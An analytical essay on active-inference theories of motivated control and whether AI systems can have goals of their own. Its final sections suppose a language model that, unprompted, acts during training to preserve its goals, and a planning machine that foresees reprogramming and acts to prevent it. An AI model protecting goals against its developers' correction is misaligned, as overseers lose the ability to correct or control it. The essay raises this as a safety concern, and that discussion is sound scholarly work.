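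Disturbing different precisions produces different problems. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated arm that had to point at whichever of three targets lit up. Lowering policy precision left the arm hovering among the targets. Lowering the precision of the link between the top level and the planning level made it slow to switch targets when a new one lit up. Raising sensory precision left the pointing fairly normal but exaggerated the arm's reflexes. Limanowski and colleagues link dopamine to the precision of policies and acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, to that of sensory signals. They link preferences only tentatively to serotonin, so preferences, which rank the goals in the 2018 theory, have the weakest connection to brain chemistry.

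The closest thing to a test of that part is a simulation in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026). The agent lives on a grid of 36 squares and dies if it runs out of food, water or oxygen. It has to go underwater to drink, so relieving thirst uses up oxygen. When a need becomes urgent, the agent can either sense that need more accurately and the other two less accurately, or increase its preference for whatever relieves the need, so that its preference for food rises with estimated hunger and its preference for water rises with estimated thirst.

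An agent that neither sharpened its sensing nor strengthened its preferences survived for 56 per cent of the available time. Sharper sensing alone raised this to 83 per cent, and both changes together raised it to 94 per cent. Stronger preferences alone gave 67 per cent, a gain too uncertain to rely on, but on 72 further maps they improved survival by 8 percentage points on average. Sharper sensing mainly made the agent more certain about the state of its body, while stronger preferences mainly kept its body further from the lethal limits. Survival time alone does not show which method an agent used, and Grimbly and colleagues warn that fitting models to animal behaviour has the same limitation.

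This shows that letting bodily needs scale preferences can help an agent stay alive. But the agent has a single level and follows a rule the researchers wrote, whereas in the 2018 theory a motivational hierarchy infers how much each goal matters. None of these studies tests whether such a hierarchy sets the precision of goals in a control hierarchy.

Choices between cakes could in principle test whether dieting lowers the precision of taste preferences or merely subtracts a fixed penalty from every cake. If two cakes are equally bad for the diet and have log preferences of 2 and 1 for taste, the diner ordinarily picks the tastier one 73 per cent of the time. If the diet lowers the precision of taste to 0.5, this falls to 62 per cent, so a dieter who does have cake should be less particular about which one. A fixed penalty would cancel out, leaving the figure at 73 per cent. A drop in policy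 precision would also make the diner less particular about cakes, but it would do the same for two equally tasty dishes that differ in calories, where the 2018 theory predicts that a dieter becomes more particular.

A positive result would not distinguish the two theories, because in Keramati and Gutkin's reward-based theory, hunger also widens the difference in value between a large meal and a small one. To favour the 2018 theory, researchers would need to find the signal that changes the weights and show that it comes from the motivational system.

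### Where the two hierarchies might be in the brain

Pezzulo and colleagues place the control hierarchy in the dorsolateral (upper outer) part of the frontal lobe. It runs from the premotor cortex at the back, which controls immediate actions, to the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which guides behavior on particular occasions. The motivational hierarchy begins with structures such as the hypothalamus, amygdala and insula, which handle bodily states and emotional responses. Above them, the hippocampus and the ventromedial (lower inner) prefrontal cortex process more general context. The top level may include the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, which researchers associate with resisting cravings to pursue long-term aims.

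Some evidence suggests that higher motivational levels influence lower ones, as the theory requires. When an animal learns that a signal no longer predicts something unpleasant or rewarding, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex inhibits the amygdala. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus also strengthens that region's connection with the ventromedial cortex. On the control side, *Belief inference for hierarchical hidden states in spatial navigation* reports a similar gradient deeper in the brain. People in a virtual maze had to infer their own location, which required a mental model of the maze, and the position of a door, which they could infer from observations alone. Inferring their location involved the front of the putamen, a structure that helps select actions, and inferring the door's position involved the back.

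The broad division between dorsolateral control and ventromedial value was already widely accepted in 2018, so further evidence for it does little to support this theory in particular. The theory adds the claim that ventromedial areas send precision to dorsolateral areas, which use it to weight goals. How these areas interact is also the least settled part of the anatomy. Alexander and Womelsdorf (2021), in *Interactions of Medial and Lateral Prefrontal Cortex in Hierarchical Predictive Coding*, describe the interaction as still open to debate and find none of the proposed roles specific enough to explain in detail how the medial and lateral areas work together from moment to moment.

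### Wanting what one does not expect

The scheme depends on treating a goal as an outcome with a high prior probability, which makes wanting look like a kind of expecting. But people often want what they don't expect. A patient waiting for a test result may hope it is negative while being fairly sure it will be positive. People can also expect an outcome, such as a parking fine, without wanting it. Beliefs and desires respond differently to evidence, too. A patient who learns that the result is positive should stop believing it might be negative, but has no reason to stop wishing it were. The philosopher Colin Klein and the psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press have raised objections of this kind.

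The objection is strongest against the simplest models, such as one in which a finger moves because the model predicts that it will be somewhere else. In these models, a single prior serves as both forecast and goal. The prediction is false while the finger is still, and the finger will move only if the prediction isn't corrected to match its current position. According to Limanowski and colleagues, the model prevents this correction by temporarily reducing the precision of the signals from the muscles, so the evidence that the finger hasn't moved yet has little effect.

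Models that plan don't need this trick. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer answer the objection by arguing that preferences and ordinary beliefs are separate parts of the model. Grimbly and colleagues make the same distinction in their simulation. One set of numbers describes the body's probable state, another describes the observations the agent wants, and changing one doesn't change the other. The patient's model, like that of the hungry passenger on the stalled train, can therefore contain both the hope and the forecast, and no evidence about the result will make the two match.

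This reply answers the objection but makes the original claim less striking. If the model stores preferences separately, protects them from evidence and uses them only to choose between policies, the preferences do what desires do in everyday psychology. Calling them prior probabilities helps to explain curiosity, but it doesn't show that desires are beliefs. In 2018, Pezzulo and colleagues listed as an open question whether their scheme maps onto the usual distinction between belief and desire or replaces it.

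In these models, wanting an outcome can still influence how strongly a person expects it, through action. A diner who has a 0.73 probability of choosing cake should also expect, with the same probability, to be eating cake in a few minutes. Pezzulo and colleagues add that very precise policies produce an optimism bias, a belief that the preferred outcome is already on its way. If wanting affects expecting only through action, people should be overoptimistic about outcomes they think they can influence, such as finishing a project on time, but not about a test result already in the envelope.

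## Whether artificial systems could have goals of their own

People say that thermostats, navigation programs and dogs have goals, but they mean different things by it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room cools to 18. A navigation program compares several routes to the airport and picks the fastest. A hungry dog searches for food and will die if it never finds any.

A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it steers towards a set point. A navigation program has no needs, but it plans by representing a future outcome and choosing actions that would bring it about. A dog's goal arises from its own needs, because it must eat to survive. A system can have a goal in one of these senses without having one in the others. A bacterium, for example, has needs but hardly plans.

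Authors who disagree about whether machines have goals are often using the word in different senses. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and the biologist Michael Levin (2026) start from a definition of a goal as a preferred state that a system moves towards, whether or not the system knows anything about it. This definition covers cases from developmental biology. If an experimenter grafts a tail onto a salamander's flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb and the cells at its tip become fingers, although no single cell knows what a finger is. The 2018 theory of motivated control, by contrast, is mainly about planning. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) set a much higher standard, asking how to build agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals.

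### How Pezzulo's position developed

Pezzulo and colleagues ended their 2018 paper with a list of open questions, including whether their scheme could help engineers design robots that pursue hierarchical goals. This question is about planning. A delivery robot might adopt the subgoal of calling a lift to reach the fifth floor, and the engineering would be the same whether or not the aim of delivering parcels was in any sense the robot's own.

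Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning* (2024), contrasted organisms with "passive" AI, which learns from data others have selected rather than data it gathers by acting. An organism uses its model to control the interactions that keep it alive, so the model must predict how the organism's actions will change what it senses. According to the paper's highlights, which appear in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), purposive interaction also gives organisms a sense of mattering. On this view, a language model can learn about food from text, but whether anyone eats does not matter to it.

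Pezzulo and Levin argued in 2026 that organisms set and pursue their own goals from the beginning of life, whereas people program artificial systems and supply them with data and goals. They propose rating every system on three scales: how flexibly it solves a given kind of problem, how far it can move on to new problems and goals, and how autonomous it is. Current AI can rate highly on flexibility, but it rates lower on the other two scales as long as designers have to keep supplying its objectives.

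In July 2026, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues repeated the point in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that organisms have needs and goals from the outset, while people typically impose them later on current AI systems.

Both 2026 papers include qualifications. Pezzulo and Levin do not rule out machines in principle. They say that autonomy is a precondition for everything else in organisms "but not necessarily in artificial systems", and that AI is already becoming more autonomous. In July, Pezzulo and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution, and they left open whether the passive approach will ever reach a limit.

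### Three premises

The argument that present-day AI has no goals of its own rests on three premises: that an organism's goals serve its continued existence, that current AI gets its goals from outside, and that autonomy is hard to add to a system late in its development.

The goals most closely tied to the body serve survival. In the 2015 account by Pezzulo and colleagues, a goal is the sensory state that an animal must produce to keep its body within a viable range. But in that account goals can also become independent of the drives that gave rise to them, and Pezzulo and Levin go further, pointing out that people can sacrifice self-preservation for a long-term commitment or a social value. A hunger striker's goal, for example, doesn't serve their own survival.

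If human goals can be independent of bodily needs, Pezzulo has to explain why a machine's goals must begin in a body. The best answer available to him is that the needs have to come first. The July 2026 paper describes the system that regulates the body as a core mechanism of valuation, which signals whether things are going well or badly for the organism without any reward from outside. People can then learn to value other things, such as going to restaurants. This is a good argument that a learner needs some initial standard of success before it can acquire further goals, but it doesn't show that the standard has to concern a body. A programmer could give a machine a different standard, and the machine could learn goals from it that the programmer never listed.

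Current AI gets its goals from outside. Pezzulo and Levin note that researchers select the data, define the tasks, monitor success and often shape the rewards, even when they call the training "self-supervised". But evolution also gives animals goals they did not choose, such as keeping the body at 37 degrees. Pezzulo and Levin partly answer this by arguing that evolution could not prepare organisms in advance for dangers such as driving too fast, so it produced general ways of learning that let them create and refine goals for themselves. That is a difference of degree, and it shrinks as AI systems learn more from their own experience.

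One of Pezzulo and Levin's examples shows that the source of a goal does little to determine whether the goal is a system's own. Researchers can inject cells of a frog embryo with RNA for ion channels, which changes the electrical pattern across the tissue and leads the surrounding cells to build an eye in an unusual place. If the researchers inject only a few cells, those cells recruit their neighbours to complete the eye. The living tissue pursues this goal even though it came from a laboratory. The consequences of failure better distinguish living systems from artificial ones. An animal that fails to regulate its temperature dies, whereas a language model that scores badly may be no worse off, although its developers may retrain or replace it.

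Switching from reinforcement learning to active inference would not give a machine goals of its own either. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out that these agents generally cannot learn what they should do. A designer must specify their preferences in advance, which amounts to designing a reward function.

Torresan and colleagues also showed that the preferences a designer chooses affect how much agents explore as well as where they go. They trained 40 simulated agents to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Half the agents had a fixed preference for the final square, while the other half had a different preference for each step, which marked out a route. The preferences could also be "hard", with nearly all the probability on one square, or "soft", with the probability spread over several. From the eighth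 of 200 episodes onwards, all ten agents with a marked route and hard preferences reached the corner every time. Agents without a marked route were less reliable, with at least 60 per cent reaching the corner in most later episodes, but they eventually found all six of the shortest paths and learned more about the grid.

Torresan and colleagues cite exceptions in which agents learn their preferences, in one case from experts. An agent that learns what to want from an expert still gets its goal from someone else, though people acquire many of their goals the same way.

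The remaining premise is that autonomy is hard to add late. Pezzulo and Levin argue that autonomy depends on how a system learns, and that organisms learn by acting from the start. The philosopher Kathryn Nave gives a different reason in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*. She argues that all the parts of a living system depend on one another, so an engineer can't build them one at a time. A heart needs lungs to supply it with oxygen, and lungs soon die without a heart.

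Nave's argument is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could add a metabolism to a finished language model, but a weaker reason to doubt that other kinds of autonomy can come late. Pezzulo and Levin describe progress on the "harness", the program around a model that organises its use of tools and its flow of information, and an engineer can build a harness for a model that has already learned from text. The July 2026 paper is more cautious than Pezzulo and Levin on a related point. It raises but does not answer the question of whether the capacity for rich social interaction and alignment with human values can come late or has to be there from the start.

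### Self-maintenance and habits

Enactivists, who hold that mind is continuous with life, set a stricter condition for having goals, which is that a system must be both autonomous and adaptive. Kiverstein and colleagues explain that each process in an autonomous system enables at least one other process in it, and would break down without the support of at least one other. A cell is an example, since its membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions rebuild the membrane. An adaptive system can detect when it is approaching the limits of its survival and change course before reaching them. Food is then good for the system and poison bad for it, regardless of what an observer thinks.

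Machines of this kind have proved difficult to build, so some enactivists propose starting with habits instead of metabolism. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of smoking a cigarette in the morning. Repeating the habit sustains the processes behind it in the brain, muscles and surroundings, and the habit may die out if the smoker stops. A robot that acquired such habits would judge situations by whether they helped to keep its habits going. It would not need a living body, but its own goals could be useless or harmful, as smoking is to the smoker.

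Kiverstein and colleagues argue that free energy models can capture this sort of autonomy. Such models can also describe two pendulums that hang from the same beam and come to swing in step, so to exclude such simple cases they require that the system select actions by expected free energy. Their example is a simulated bacterium that swam forwards when it expected to find more food and otherwise tumbled into a new direction. To represent processes that support one another, they would give each process a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between its inside and its outside. One process enables another when its outputs keep the other's inputs within the range that the other needs. They leave the formal models to future research.

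Critics doubt that the mathematics of active inference allows a system to have goals of its own. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argue that a system that keeps returning to the same set of states loses the effects of its history, whereas organisms go through lasting changes such as metamorphosis. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argue that the equations apply only if agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, which rules out an agent that regulates the relationship. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the models are idealisations, and that a real system can violate their assumptions temporarily while conforming to them on average. This is a fair defence of the models as approximations, but Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptivity occurs in moments of abrupt change, which may be when the approximation fails.

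They also concede that a model of autonomy may not itself be autonomous. The simulated bacterium takes in no matter or energy and does nothing to rebuild itself. The same is true of the agent that Grimbly and colleagues simulated, which "dies" without oxygen only because the program ends the run. A robot that had to find its own electricity and replace its own worn parts would be a better candidate for autonomy, because failure would damage it. Pezzulo and Levin list a similar milestone for artificial systems, maintaining the conditions they need to keep going, and say that research on machine intelligence rarely addresses this side of autonomy.

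### The agents of late 2026

In July 2026 Pezzulo and colleagues wrote that current approaches to AI "largely lack autonomy and goals". If having a goal means planning for an outcome, this is wrong about the agents of late 2026. Software agents now work through long programming tasks, which they can hardly do without keeping an outcome in view and choosing steps that lead to it. Pezzulo and Levin themselves say that keeping goals coherent over long periods is foundational to the definition of "AI agents". The claim is still right if having a goal means having needs, because an agent works towards what a user asked for and its own existence doesn't depend on the result.

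A system that protected its goals would be harder to classify. An example would be a language model that, without prompting, reasoned about how its behaviour during training would shape later models and acted to preserve goals it believed its developers wanted.

This would meet the planning sense if the reasoning really guided the model's behaviour, because the model would be representing a future outcome, the character of later models, and considering its present actions in that light. The goal would not arise from the model's own needs, since the model would attribute it to its developers and its own upkeep would not be at stake. Yet Pezzulo and Levin count the ability to maintain and protect primary goals as part of autonomy, and the model would have something like that ability without having a body to maintain. If such a case occurred, it would suggest that the protection of goals can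 develop separately from self-maintenance, although the two go together in organisms.

Pezzulo and Levin call for experiments to test whether a system generates its own goals or inherits them, and suggest borrowing methods from animal research, such as changing the conditions and observing what the system does. In the imagined case, researchers could credibly tell the model that its developers now wanted it to have different goals. If it then protected the new goals, its underlying goal would be to do what the developers want. If it kept protecting the old ones, they would be its own in a stronger sense, wherever they came from.

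### Goals that resist correction

A model that protected its goals in this way could protect bad ones just as well. This would be a danger even in a system without a metabolism, so proof that AI lacks needs of its own would not establish that it is safe.

Pezzulo's proposals could make the problem worse. Pezzulo and Levin say that the goals fundamental to an organism's survival are relatively resistant to revision by evidence. An overheating animal, for example, goes on predicting a body temperature of 37 degrees. They suggest that future machines might also have mechanisms for protecting goals, with some goals open to revision within protected limits. Such a machine might resist correction, though this is an inference from their proposal and not something they say. If nothing it observes can change a core goal, telling it that the goal is mistaken won't change it either. Its developers could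 still alter its program, but a machine that plans might foresee this and act to prevent it. If the goal were a good one, protecting it would be useful, because the machine would be harder for a malicious user to corrupt. Much would depend on whether the developers had chosen the right goals to protect and kept a way of changing them.

Pezzulo and Levin write that if a machine rebuilds itself, so that both its program and its hardware keep changing, it becomes unclear how to tell whether the program still has the same purpose, or how to evaluate and control the system reliably. They also compare what might happen in machines made of autonomous parts to cancer, in which cells stop serving the body and go back to pursuing their own survival and reproduction. This does not happen in present-day machines because their parts have very little autonomy.

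Pezzulo suggests aligning such systems by having them learn through social interaction. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared Worlds, Shared Minds*, called for AI embedded in the physical and social world, and the July 2026 paper develops the idea. People learn much of what they know by doing things together, and so come to share a picture of the world that includes moral and social norms. AI systems that learned through continuous interaction with people might likewise acquire representations that fit human values, which could make them safer. The paper reports no experiment on this, so the suggestion remains untested.

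One reason for doubt is that, according to the paper, humans' care for others and reliable adherence to ethical limits depend on the bodily and emotional systems that support empathy and attachment. A machine without anything comparable might learn norms only as facts about people. In active inference terms, its model would accurately predict that people disapprove of lying, but its prior preferences would give honesty no special weight. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest building analogous mechanisms into machines. Researchers could test whether social learning adds anything by training some agents through interaction and others on recordings of the same interactions, then comparing how often each group keeps to a norm when breaking it would benefit the agent and nobody appears to be watching.
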